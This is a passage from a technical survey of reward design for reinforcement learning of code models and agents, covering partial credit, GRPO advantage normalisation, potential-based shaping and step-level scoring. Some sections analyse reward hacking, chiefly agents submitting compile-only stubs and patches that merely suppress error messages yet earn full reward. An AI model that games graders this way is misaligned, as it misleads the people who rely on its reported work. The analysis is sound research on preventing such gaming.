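Under the binary reward, 84.25% of patches compiled. Li and colleagues report 87.75% for the layered run in one comparison and 86.25% in another, a difference of 14 or eight tasks, and either could be due to chance. The gap was wider for individual file edits, which succeeded 79.1% of the time in the layered run and 71.7% in the binary run. The binary run also ran out of turns more often. These figures give some support to the claim that the middle value made the agent's behaviour more orderly, but each reward had only one run. Li and colleagues report a significance test for a later gain, from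 48.0% to 53.0% when they added scores for individual steps, but none for the half-point gap.

The experiment is also a weak test of the main argument for partial credit, which is that right repairs are rare early in training. The binary run branched off from the layered run after 239 steps, so it had already benefited from the middle value. Right repairs were also not especially rare to begin with. The original model's success rate was 38.5%, far above CodeT5's 2% on APPS. If every task had that 38.5% chance of success, only about 2% of groups of eight would contain no right repair, though the true share would be higher because real tasks vary in difficulty.

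Whether a patch that compiles earns 0.5 or 1 depends on the judging model. Li and colleagues had people check 400 patches that compiled, half of which the judge had accepted. The judge agreed with the human reviewers on 90% of the patches. Of the 200 it accepted, the reviewers rejected 24, including 11 that only suppressed the error message. Some shortcuts that should have earned 0.5 therefore earned the full reward. If the judge still fails after its retries, the patch keeps 0.5, so an infrastructure fault can halve the reward for a correct repair.

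### How much credit is too much

Like credit for passing some of the tests, credit for compiling makes a safe failure more attractive. Suppose the agent can submit an empty stub, which is certain to compile but wrong, for a reward of 0.5. It could instead attempt a real repair, which earns 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise fails to compile and earns 0. The attempt's average reward is $p$, so the stub is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

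The threshold falls if a failed repair often still compiles. If that happens with probability $q$, the attempt earns $p + 0.5q(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 0.5 when

$$p > \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

In the evaluation of the layered run, about 74% of the incorrect patches still compiled, using the lower of the two compile rates. With $q = 0.74$, a repair is worth attempting if it has more than about a 21% chance of success. The agent can also compile before it submits and return to a safer patch if the repair goes wrong. The 50% figure is the worst case and applies mainly near the end of a rollout, when no turns are left to undo a mistake.

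The markers distort this choice much less, even though they give more detail about a failure. Compared with a script that fails at once, one that prints all seven markers and then fails earns 0.7 more, while a valid script scoring 0.8 earns 10.8 more. An ambitious script that will either succeed or fail immediately is therefore a better choice than one that prints every marker and then fails if its chance of success is above 0.7/10.8, or about 6.5%.

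| Reward | Immediate failure | Late failure | Success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven markers | −10 | −9.3 | 0.8 | Above 6.5% |
| Credit for compiling in *AMDKernelVault* | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | Above 29% |
| Layered reward for code repair | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Above 50% |

The effect of the credit depends on how much of the distance from total failure to success it covers. With $q = 0$ and success worth 1, a credit of 0.1 for compiling would lower the threshold from 50% to 10% and still rank a patch that compiles above one that doesn't. It would also avoid the extra caution caused by a penalty as large as −10. Li and colleagues didn't try other values, so it is unknown whether 0.1 would be enough to guide early training.

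### Credit for work the agent did not submit

A program can also fail late because the agent runs out of time. Song, Huang and colleagues give half credit here too, for a correct patch that the agent never submitted. A stub or partial fix can't earn this credit, because the tests must first confirm the repair. The half reward does change how long the agent should keep working.

Suppose an agent has a patch with a 60% chance of being correct, and further testing would raise that to 80%. Let $d$ be the chance that it finishes testing and submits before its budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the patch it has by then earns half credit. Further testing is worthwhile when $0.8\,(d + 0.5(1-d)) > 0.6$, or when $d$ is above 50%. If unsubmitted patches earned nothing, $d$ would have to be above 75%, and if they earned full credit, the agent would have no reason to submit.

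Before reinforcement learning, the agent tended to submit early. Afterwards, its rollouts most often lasted 120 to 140 turns, out of a maximum of 150, and it ran tests and edited files more. The environment reported the number of remaining turns after every step to help the agent plan. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the 32-billion-parameter agent resolved rose from 57.8% to 61.4% over the whole reinforcement-learning stage.

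Song, Huang and colleagues report that both obvious alternatives failed. One gave unsubmitted work a reward of zero, and the other masked the rollouts that ran out of budget, as the earlier DeepSWE project had recommended. In both cases, the average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. Masking had worked for DeepSWE, and they attribute the difference to DeepSWE's easier tasks and to their own agent's prior training on long demonstrations.

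Another possible reason is that a masked rollout brings no penalty, so the update didn't discourage the agent from running out of turns. The comparison can't confirm this, because the system built by Song, Huang and colleagues both rewards correct unsubmitted patches and trains on wrong ones as failures, while masking does neither. They also report no runs with a larger or smaller share of the reward, so the experiment supports grading unfinished work but not the choice of one half specifically.

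### When extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Each of these schemes adds reward for something other than finishing the task. A theorem from 1999 describes when such additions are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, consider an agent that moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each move. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

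$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. By the theorem, adding $F$ leaves the best policies unchanged whatever potential the designer picks, and no other form of added reward guarantees this for every task, apart from rescaling the original reward.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over a rollout that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

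$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

No cycle of states therefore brings a net benefit, as *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) explains, so an agent can't gain by loading the data, deleting it and loading it again.

The start term, $\Phi(s_0)$, is the same for every rollout of a task, but the end term depends on how the rollout finished. For tasks that end, the guarantee therefore also requires that the leftover term not depend on the agent's actions, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states. The usual way to meet this requirement is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

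Credit for a late failure breaks this condition. Suppose the potential is 0.1 for each marker reached, with $\gamma = 1$. A script that reaches seven markers collects 0.7. If it then crashes, it enters a final state with a potential of zero and loses the 0.7, so it ends with the same total as a script that failed on its first import. Yang and colleagues let the script keep the 0.7, which amounts to giving one kind of failed final state a higher potential than another. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that this method of shaping can't give good and bad final states different potentials.

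Shaping that satisfies the condition can still help an agent that learns from rewards during the rollout. The +0.1 arrives as soon as the data loads, so a learner that estimates the value of each state finds out early that loading data is progress. But Yang and colleagues' agent writes its whole script in a single action, so the shaping term would reduce to the constant $-\Phi(s_0)$. The term would also reduce to this constant in GRPO when it uses only the total reward of each rollout. Every rollout in a group would receive the same constant, and subtracting the group mean would remove it. In both settings, partial credit has an effect only if it violates the condition.

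Breaking the condition can change the best policy, but it doesn't always. If the agent can identify a patch that is certain to work, that patch earns 1 and remains the best choice as long as a stub earns less than 1. The best policy can change when even the best available attempt might fail, perhaps because the agent can't see how the grader will judge it or because the repair is at the limit of its ability. If the real repair has a 40% chance of success and otherwise fails immediately, it is the best choice under the binary reward, but the stub is the best choice under the layered one.

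A trainer may accept that risk for a while. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves non-zero potentials on final states because the stronger incentive can speed up learning, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy for the original task. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is to give partial credit early in training and withdraw it once successes are common. Li and colleagues' binary run in effect did this by dropping the middle value after 239 steps. Its final accuracy was practically the same as that of the run that kept the value. Switching from graded to pass/fail rewards similarly made little difference on contest problems.

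## What happens to error penalties when rewards are normalised within a group

GRPO trains on the advantage, which is a rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A penalty of −1 for a compile error can therefore have a large effect in one group and almost none in another, and training can even make a penalised crash more likely. The figures below use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts $n$. Some implementations divide by $n-1$ instead, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.

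### Penalties and partial credit are the same thing

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number $a$ and then adds $b$. The mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu + b$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$, and the changes cancel:

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Adding 1 to CodeRL's four rewards and halving them turns −1 (compile error), −0.6 (runtime error), −0.3 (failed test) and +1 (all tests passed) into 0, 0.2, 0.35 and 1. Under GRPO, these two sets of rewards are equivalent, even though the first punishes compile errors and the second has no negative rewards but awards 0.2 for compiling. The only two real choices are where to place a runtime error and a failed test between the worst outcome and the best.

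The same rescaling makes other schemes easier to compare. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write fast programs. A response with no program gets a reward of −0.05, a program that doesn't compile gets 0, one that crashes gets 0.05, and one that produces wrong output gets 0.10. A correct program gets between 0.15 and 1.26, depending on its speed.

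| Scheme | Values as written | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | −1, −0.6, −0.3, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.35, 1 |
| Repository repair by Pu and colleagues | −0.2, 0, 1 | 0, 0.17, 1 |
| Layered reward of Li and colleagues | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Jing and colleagues | −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10, then 0.15 to 1.26 | 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.11, then 0.15 to 1 |

Pu and colleagues distrust partial credit, but when rewards are normalised within a group, their −0.2 penalty for leaving nothing to test has the same effect as partial credit of 0.17 for any patch that applies but fails the tests.

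This equivalence holds only partly for PPO. Its value model learns to predict the new rewards, so a constant added to every final reward disappears from the advantages once the model has adjusted. Basic PPO doesn't remove the scale, though. Rewards ten times as large produce advantages ten times as large, which reduces the relative weight of any penalty for drifting from the original model. Optimisers that adapt their step size offset a constant factor in the whole update, so Tian and Yang omit such a factor from theirs. But these optimisers can't restore the balance between the reward and a separate drift penalty.

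The equivalence also fails if the designer rescales only part of the reward. If Tian and Yang multiplied their scores by ten without changing the penalty for running time, the agent could spend ten times as long on the same improvement.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

Suppose a model samples eight programs for a hard problem, and they are scored with CodeRL's reward values. Three don't compile, four crash and one gives a wrong answer. The mean reward is −0.7125 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the advantages are −1.19 for each compile error, +0.46 for each crash and +1.70 for the wrong answer. Training therefore makes the crashing programs more likely, and their combined advantage of +1.86 is slightly larger than that of the one program that ran to the end.

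Under a pass/fail reward, all eight score zero, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The model may still change a little. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that GRPO usually includes a term that keeps the policy close to a reference model, and that this term still applies when every advantage is zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences between failures count as much as success. The wrong answer's advantage of +1.70 is close to the +1.73 that a correct program earns under pass/fail rewards when two of eight succeed. Choosing smaller failure values doesn't prevent this. Jing and colleagues' four failure values span only 0.15, yet they would give this group advantages of −1.13, +0.38 and +1.89. Li and colleagues' layered reward produces exactly the same advantages for a group of three patches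 that don't compile, four that compile but make the wrong repair, and one correct repair.

If a group contains only two kinds of outcome, the size of the gap between their rewards doesn't affect the normalised advantages. In a group of one crash and seven compile errors, the crash gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx +2.65$ whether the designer scored it 0.4 or 0.001 above a compile error. Pu and colleagues warn that a lone success in a group of $n$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, which lets one lucky rollout dominate the group's update. With graded penalties, a lone crash can get the same advantage.

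The crashes lose their positive advantage as soon as a success appears. The next table replaces crashing programs in the example with correct ones:

| Group of eight | Compile error | Crash | Wrong answer | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 compile errors, 4 crashes, 1 wrong answer | −1.19 | +0.46 | +1.70 | – |
| 3 compile errors, 3 crashes, 1 wrong answer, 1 pass | −0.79 | −0.14 | +0.34 | +2.44 |
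| 3 compile errors, 2 crashes, 1 wrong answer, 2 passes | −0.87 | −0.36 | +0.02 | +1.66 |

A simple rule gives the turning point for a single level of partial credit. If $m$ rollouts in a group of $n$ earn a credit of $v$, $k$ pass for a reward of 1 and the rest score 0, the credit is above the group mean when

$$v > \frac{k}{n-m}$$

Training therefore favours the partial success until the share of passes among the other rollouts reaches $v$, which is half for Li and colleagues' credit of 0.5 and a tenth for a credit of 0.1. When nothing passes, even a tiny credit has its full effect, so a smaller credit mainly makes training stop favouring the partial success sooner.

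### When learning from failures helps

Reinforcing the best failures is useful if they are a step towards a solution. For a model whose code rarely compiles, code that compiles but crashes may be such a step. But GRPO gives the whole rollout one advantage, so it also reinforces the mistakes in those failures.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real group of eight failures. Four attempts used up their text allowance without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth ended after one failed call. The other three ran the interpreter up to the turn limit and settled on an algorithm with a basic error. With pass/fail rewards, the model learns nothing from this group under GRPO. If a trainer gave the three wrong answers a higher reward than the five other attempts, each wrong answer would get an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others −0.77. The model would learn to use the interpreter,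 which is progress, but it would also become more likely to write the faulty algorithm.

Groups with no full pass can be common. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train models of 9 and 27 billion parameters to turn programming problems into formal specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They put each attempt through six checks and base its reward on the first one it fails. For example, an attempt gets 0.1 if it doesn't compile and 0.4 if it fails only the last check, on overall quality. When they replayed the training rollouts, 47% of the smaller model's specification groups and 37% of the larger model's contained no full pass. The graded rewards still differed within 86.2% and 87.9% of those groups, respectively, which gave GRPO a training signal.

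Wang, Yuan and colleagues also trained the same models to write programs, with a reward of 0.5 for a correct program that was too slow. Early in the larger model's training, few groups contained a fast, correct program, and slow, correct ones had an average advantage of +0.10. Their share of all correct programs rose as high as 67.4%. As fast programs appeared, the average advantage of slow ones fell to −0.17, and their share had dropped to 0.4% by the end of training. The smaller model solved fewer problems, and slow programs still made up 30.4% of its correct ones at the end. Partial credit worked as a temporary step where full success followed, but less well where full success stayed rare.

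Jing and colleagues tested the failure values more directly, by training with and without them on the same 1,413 tasks. The original model produced correct, working programs for 11.1% of 306 test tasks. Training with the full reward raised this to 54.6%, compared with 39.5% without graded failures. However, a plain pass/fail reward, which doesn't grade failures either, reached 50.0%, which weakens the evidence that grading failures helps. Removing either of two small speed bonuses also lowered the score by about 14 points, a surprisingly large effect for bonuses of 0.16 and 0.10. Each version was trained only once, so chance differences between runs may explain much of this. Jing and colleagues say that the results can't establish that each component is necessary.

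The possible gain also depends on how many groups contain only failures. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trains a model to debug programs, with six attempts in each group. All six attempts failed in only 14% of groups and passed in 51%, so with unit tests as the only reward, every advantage was zero in 65% of groups. A reward that also gives credit for each fault repaired and favours small edits cut this to 39%, and in most of the remaining groups all six attempts made the same correct fix. A rival method, EA-GRPO, multiplies its penalty for large edits by the test result, so the penalty is zero for every failed attempt and can't separate one failure from another.

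Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that a failure should never have a positive advantage. They raise the baseline to a minimum standard of correctness whenever the group mean falls below it:

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min}},\ \mu)$$

With a threshold of 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the eight failures in the example each get −1, −0.6 or −0.3. Training makes all of them less likely, compile errors most of all. Garg and colleagues report that models trained this way generalise better outside their training domain, but their models rate the correctness of programs and don't write code. CodeRL did worse when trained on raw negative scores for failures, which is a reason for caution with models that write code.

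### A single crash among good results

An extreme failure value causes a different problem when most rollouts succeed. Suppose seven valid runs in a group of eight score 0.60, 0.65 and so on up to 0.90, and the eighth crashes. The table shows how the advantages depend on the score for the crash:

| Score for the crash | Best valid run | Worst valid run | Difference between them | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
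| −10 | +0.42 | +0.34 | 0.08 | −2.64 |
| −1 | +0.63 | +0.12 | 0.51 | −2.61 |
| 0 | +0.92 | −0.21 | 1.13 | −2.48 |
| 0.55 | +1.53 | −1.09 | 2.62 | −1.53 |

With a crash reward of −10, training favours the worst valid run almost as much as the best, so the agent learns little from the group beyond avoiding crashes. The harsher penalty doesn't discourage crashing much more either, because the crashed run's advantage can never fall below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65. Lowering the crash reward from 0 to −10 strengthens the push against the crash by about 7% and removes about 93% of the difference in advantage between the best and worst valid runs.

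The damage depends on how often crashes occur. If each rollout had a 10% chance of crashing, about 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one crash. In the other groups, all eight scores would be valid and spread out normally. An agent that soon stops crashing would lose little, and it may be reasonable for it to learn to avoid crashes before it learns to improve results. An agent that continues to crash occasionally because it tries ambitious changes would keep losing information about which changes worked best.

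The machine-learning agents with a failure score of −10 were trained with PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. Using the same score with GRPO would cause the compression shown in the table.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Small differences between failure rewards then stay small, so a designer can keep their effect slight by setting the rewards close together. In the all-failure group, CodeRL's values give advantages of −0.29 for a compile error, +0.11 for a runtime error and +0.41 for a wrong answer. A correct program in a group with two passes and six wrong answers gets +0.98. With Jing and colleagues' smaller values, the wrong answer's advantage in the all-failure group falls to +0.06.

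This doesn't make an extreme penalty safe. With a crash at −10, the best and worst valid runs get +1.49 and +1.19, and the crash gets −9.41. The 0.30 difference between the valid runs no longer depends on the crash, but the push against the crash is about 31 times that difference. The trainer still needs a moderate failure value and now also has to choose the overall reward scale.

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) trains code agents with this mean-only advantage. Wang, Yuan and colleagues instead subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the overall scale steady without giving every group the same spread. This suits their rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1. With a failure value of −10, however, crashes on a few tasks would shrink the advantages on every task in the batch. Both systems also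 make several other changes, so their overall results don't show how much the change in normalisation contributes.

### Replacing groups that give no signal

DAPO, another variant of GRPO from March 2025, introduced dynamic sampling, which discards groups in which every attempt has the same outcome and samples others to fill the batch. This keeps groups that provide no learning signal out of the update, but it doesn't help the model learn from a task it always fails.

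Graded penalties also require a definition of a uniform group. The all-failure group above has three different rewards, so a filter that removes only groups with identical rewards would keep it. *Groupwise Agentic Grading* keeps only groups with both a pass and a failure, a rule that would discard this group. The choice of failure values would then matter only in groups with at least one pass. For the smaller AuXSpec model, this rule would discard 47% of specification groups because they contain no pass, so training would require sampling about 1.9 groups for each one kept, and more if every attempt passed in some groups.

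Pu and colleagues sample larger groups instead. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing both successes and failures, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. Redrawing groups of eight until one is mixed takes about 24 rollouts on average, compared with about 40 for groups of 32, though the larger groups often contain more than one success. In their AppWorld training, groups with no success disappeared within about ten steps. Hard tasks kept producing mixed groups after every rollout on the easy tasks was succeeding, and a run that left out the hardest tasks scored 6 points lower.

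### Separating, clipping and ranking rewards

Many rewards are sums, and *GDEPO* (2026) proves that adding other rewards to a correctness reward can give a correct rollout a negative advantage. Jing and colleagues' reward can do this too. In a group with two correct programs of the highest speed, one correct program slower than the baseline and five wrong answers, the slow program gets an advantage of −0.49 and the wrong answers get −0.59. That may be acceptable when speed is the goal, but it penalises a correct program almost as much as a wrong one.

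Partial credit for tests has a similar weakness. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives an example with 100 easy tests, which programs pass 95% of the time, and one hard test, which they pass 20% of the time. One program passes 90 easy tests and the hard one. If each easy test is worth 0.15 and the hard one 0.67, the program earns 14.17, less than the group mean of 14.38, so training makes it less likely even though it passed the hard test. Reducing the reward for each easy test to 0.0015 puts the program 0.53 above the mean.

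GDPO, published in January 2026, normalises each component of the reward separately within the group. Li and colleagues' reward, for instance, is the sum of 0.5 for compiling and 0.5 for the right repair. With three patches that don't compile, four that only compile and one right repair, the two methods give:

| Patch | Normalise the sum | Normalise each part, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.13 | −1.67 |
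| Compiles, wrong repair | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Right repair | +1.89 | +3.42 |

Normalising the repair and compile rewards separately gives more weight to the right repair, because it is rarer than compiling. But it doesn't change the direction of the update when no patch in the group makes the right repair. The repair reward then contributes zero, and the update depends only on the compile reward, which keeps its full weight.

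Clipping and ranking both limit the effect of extreme values. The last row of the crash table shows the advantages after clipping the crash reward to just below the lowest valid score, as in the hyperparameter search method described earlier. Replacing the eight rewards with their ranks from 1 to 8 gives the same advantages, whatever number the designer chose for the crash. Ranking also discards the distances between valid results, so a rise in accuracy from 0.900 to 0.901 can count as much as a rise from 0.60 to 0.90. None of the code-training studies discussed here compares clipping or ranking with ordinary normalisation.

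The advantages for each kind of failure are easy to record under any normalisation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues chose some of their reward values by replaying old rollouts and recording these advantages. Specifications that merely restated a solution's computation had a negative average advantage at a reward of 0.1, even in groups with no pass. At 0.3, their average advantage in those groups became positive. For slow but correct programs, a reward of 0.5 gave a positive advantage only in groups with fewer than two full passes. At 0.8, the advantage would have stayed positive even with six passes out of 16.

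## Using the place and text of an error as well as its type

An error message usually contains more information than a single reward can. One sample error message in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports a division by zero on line 73 of a program and the input that caused it. Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a penalty for that crash also makes the 72 lines above it less likely, even if they are all correct.

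The problem gets worse as rollouts get longer. In Li and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, the median reference repair changes three lines in one file, while a rollout late in training is about 13,000 tokens long.

### Putting the penalty on the faulty line

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tried in 2023 to put the penalty where the error was. Their system, RLTF, keeps CodeRL's fixed values for the program as a whole and adds a separate penalty of 0.3. Where it falls depends on the type of Python error:

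| Where the penalty falls | Errors |
|---|---|
| The reported line | Index, type, value, key and name errors, division by zero, failed imports, reading past the end of the input, most syntax errors, and any type not listed here |
| The whole program | Timeouts, runaway recursion, and syntax errors in programs cut off by the length limit |
| Nowhere | Unclosed triple quotes and wrong indentation, which have many causes and are hard to locate |

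The extra term in the training loss is

$$L_{\text{fine}} = -\alpha\,R_{\text{fine}} \sum_{t=S}^{E} \log p(w_t), \qquad \alpha = \frac{T}{E-S}$$

Here $p(w_t)$ is the probability the model gave to token $w_t$, $S$ and $E$ mark the start and end of the penalised stretch, $T$ is the length of the program, and $R_{\text{fine}}$ is −0.3, or 0 for the ignored errors. The factor $\alpha$ keeps the total penalty the same however short the stretch is. In a 200-token program, a penalty on the whole program weights each token by 0.3, while a penalty on a single ten-token line weights each of that line's tokens by 6.

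The gains were small. With supervised training alone, the model solved 1.30% of the APPS test problems when it wrote one program per problem. Adding the fixed values raised this to 1.37%, the line-level penalty to 1.41%, and the credit for passing some tests to 1.45%. (The 3.27% quoted earlier for RLTF includes an extra repair step at test time.) The line-level penalty thus added about two solved problems out of 5,000. It made more difference with 1,000 programs per problem, raising the share solved from 18.31% to 19.32%.

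Liu, Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of this penalty, a test missing from most work on fixed penalties. Every value from 0.1 to 0.5 gave a result between 1.36% and 1.40%, compared with 1.31% for no penalty. Using a penalty seems to have mattered more than its exact size, although all these differences are small.

In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran RLTF with a stronger model of 6.7 billion parameters and a cleaned version of APPS. The model solved 32.7% of the problems, one percentage point more than with plain PPO. The gain may be small partly because the reported line is where the program stopped, which isn't always where the fault is. A division by zero on line 73 may result from a wrong count on line 20, and RLTF would then penalise line 73, which is correct, twenty times as hard as usual. When a program runs but gives a wrong answer, no line is reported.

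Dou and colleagues' own method doesn't use the error message. It excludes from the update every token of code that the tests never executed. In one of their examples, a test input exercises only 75% of a correct solution, so the other quarter has no influence on the result. If a program crashes halfway through its only test, the same rule excludes the lines it never reached. The method also doesn't need a table of error types, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues had to write by hand for Python.

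This mask raised plain PPO's score from 31.7% to 34.6%. StepCoder also includes a curriculum that first teaches the model to complete the last part of a correct solution. With that curriculum in place, the mask added only 0.6 points, for a final score of 36.1%. Compile errors need a separate rule because none of the program runs, so a strict mask would leave the model nothing to learn from.

Both methods were designed for a model that writes one program per attempt. An agent that works over fifty turns also decides what to read, edit and test, and the line number of an error in the final run doesn't show which of those decisions was wrong. Later work therefore scores individual turns or uses the text of the error message.

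### Scoring the steps of a long rollout

Li and colleagues also use Kimi-K2.5, the language model that judges their repairs, to score each tool call. The model reads the compile error, the whole rollout and the reference repair, then gives each call a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 based on whether it moved towards the repair and whether it produced useful information. The researchers instruct the model to mark down repeated views of the same file and to score calls to the compiler relatively highly.

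The scores become weights on the update. If the agent wrote $n_i$ tokens in step $i$, the average score is

$$\bar s = \frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

and the weight on each token of the step is

$$\alpha_i = \begin{cases} s_i/\bar s & \text{if the rollout's advantage is positive} \\[4pt] c\,\max(2 - s_i/\bar s,\ 0.1) & \text{if it is negative} \end{cases}$$

The constant $c$ keeps the total weight equal to the number of tokens. For three steps of equal length, the weights might be:

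| Step | Score | Weight in a good rollout | Weight in a bad rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Call to the compiler | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Viewing the same file again | 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.83 |

The scores never enter the reward, so they can't change how the rollouts in a group rank. Li and colleagues did this because in earlier work that added step scores to the reward, models chased high-scoring steps, sometimes until training collapsed. Because the scores are used only as weights, an agent can't turn a failed rollout into a good one by calling the compiler more often.

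Adding the weights raised the share of correct repairs from 48.0% to 53.0%, and the average evaluation rollout fell from 23.50 steps to 17.02. Of the 400 evaluation tasks, 36 were solved only with the weights and 16 only without them (p ≈ 0.006). The test shows that the two trained models differ, but each was trained only once, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

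The method also does little for unscored failures. Li and colleagues apply the weights only to rollouts whose final patch compiles, because they don't want the judge to assign credit within code that can't run. When a rollout ends in a compile error, the penalty is still spread evenly across it.

### Errors that the agent goes on to fix

Many errors happen in the middle of a rollout, and the agent reads the message and fixes the code. If the trainer rewards only the final result, it doesn't penalize such an error. In a successful rollout, training even reinforces the mistaken turn, because it gets the same positive advantage as every other turn. Li and colleagues' weights can reduce that reinforcement but can't turn it into a penalty, since no weight is negative.

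Charging for every error, as ML-Agent's formula does, has its own cost: it can teach the agent not to check its work. Suppose an agent's draft contains a compile error with probability $q$. If the agent compiles before submitting, it finds the error and fixes it, and the program then passes with probability $r$ for a reward of 1. Each error that the compiler reports costs $e$. Compiling first earns $r - qe$ on average, while submitting unchecked earns $(1-q)r$, so checking is worthwhile only when

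$$e < r$$

The result doesn't depend on how often the agent makes mistakes. On a hard task where even code that compiles passes only 20% of the time, a penalty of 0.3 per reported error would favour submitting code without checking it.

If a compile error in the submitted program has its own penalty $f$, the condition becomes $e < r + f$. In this simple case, a trainer can therefore keep checking worthwhile on every task by penalizing a compile error less during the rollout than in the submitted program.

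A small penalty may still be useful for errors that bring no new information, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or rerunning a command that has just failed. A failed compilation is different because the agent often needs the error message to continue. Li and colleagues instruct their judge to make roughly this distinction.

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small general-purpose agent that goes through supervised training before reinforcement learning. When a supervised example contains an error that is later corrected, the developers leave the faulty turn out of the loss but keep it, with the resulting messages, in the context of later turns, so that the model learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. The reinforcement learning then combines outcome and process rewards to make training on long rollouts more stable.

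The same mask could be useful in reinforcement learning, where it would keep training from reinforcing the errors in a successful rollout. A trainer should apply it only to rollouts with a positive advantage, because in a failed rollout it would remove the penalty from the turns most likely to have caused the failure.

### Returning the message and rewarding what follows

A trainer can return the error message to the model and reward what it does next, instead of assigning a reward value to each error. RLEF, which Gehring and colleagues introduced in October 2024, gives the model the execution feedback, lets it revise its program and trains it with PPO. *MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to GRPO.

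In their method, the model writes eight programs for each problem, and each program's reward is the share of tests it passes. For every program that fails a test, the system adds the failed tests and error messages to the prompt, and the model writes eight more. That makes up to 72 programs per problem. The best result then passes back to the program that led to it. If a failed first attempt has reward $r_i$ and its retries have rewards $r'_{i1}, \dots, r'_{i8}$, the first attempt's new reward is

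$$\max\left(r_i,\ r'_{i1}, \dots, r'_{i8}\right)$$

A program that crashes on every test starts with a reward of 0. If one of its retries passes every test, its reward becomes 1, the same as for a program that was right the first time. The reward for a crash therefore depends on what the model could do with the error message. Taking the maximum is generous, though, because even if each retry has only a 10% chance of passing, about 57% of such crashes will still get the full reward.

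Ekbote and colleagues also consider adding the average reward of the retries, multiplied by a discount factor, to the first attempt's reward. This can give a failed first attempt a higher reward than a successful one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a program that passes 60% of its tests and whose retries average 80% would get 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.32, while a program that passes every test has no retries and would get 1.

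The table compares MURPHY, using the maximum, with GRPO at the same number of rollouts. The models trained on 1,000 problems. At test time, they either had one try or could read the results of visible tests and try up to three times.

| Model and benchmark | One try: GRPO | One try: MURPHY | Three tries: GRPO | Three tries: MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 77.4% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 86.6% |
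| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 45.9% | 44.7% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 10.6% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 41.3% | 45.5% | 43.7% | 52.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 32.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.4% |

MURPHY did better in five of the six comparisons with three tries, but in only three with one try. That would make sense for a reward that values a repairable first attempt as highly as a correct one, but some of the differences are within the reported spread. MURPHY's advantage also depends on the baseline. With three tries, OLMo trained using GRPO with only eight rollouts scored 48.2% on HumanEval, which reduces MURPHY's lead, and 6.3% on BigCodeBench-Hard, which is higher than MURPHY's score.

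*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses feedback to try to improve a model's first attempts. The model writes a program, receives feedback and writes a second program with the feedback in its prompt. Training then makes the model more likely to write good second programs when given only the original prompt.

### The model as its own teacher

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, uses the message without having the model write a second program. Their method, SDPO, works in four steps:

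1. The model writes a program $y$ for a problem $x$.
2. The sandbox runs it and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message.
3. A copy of the model, called the teacher, gets the problem and the feedback. It goes through the original program and computes, at each position, how probable every possible next token now is.
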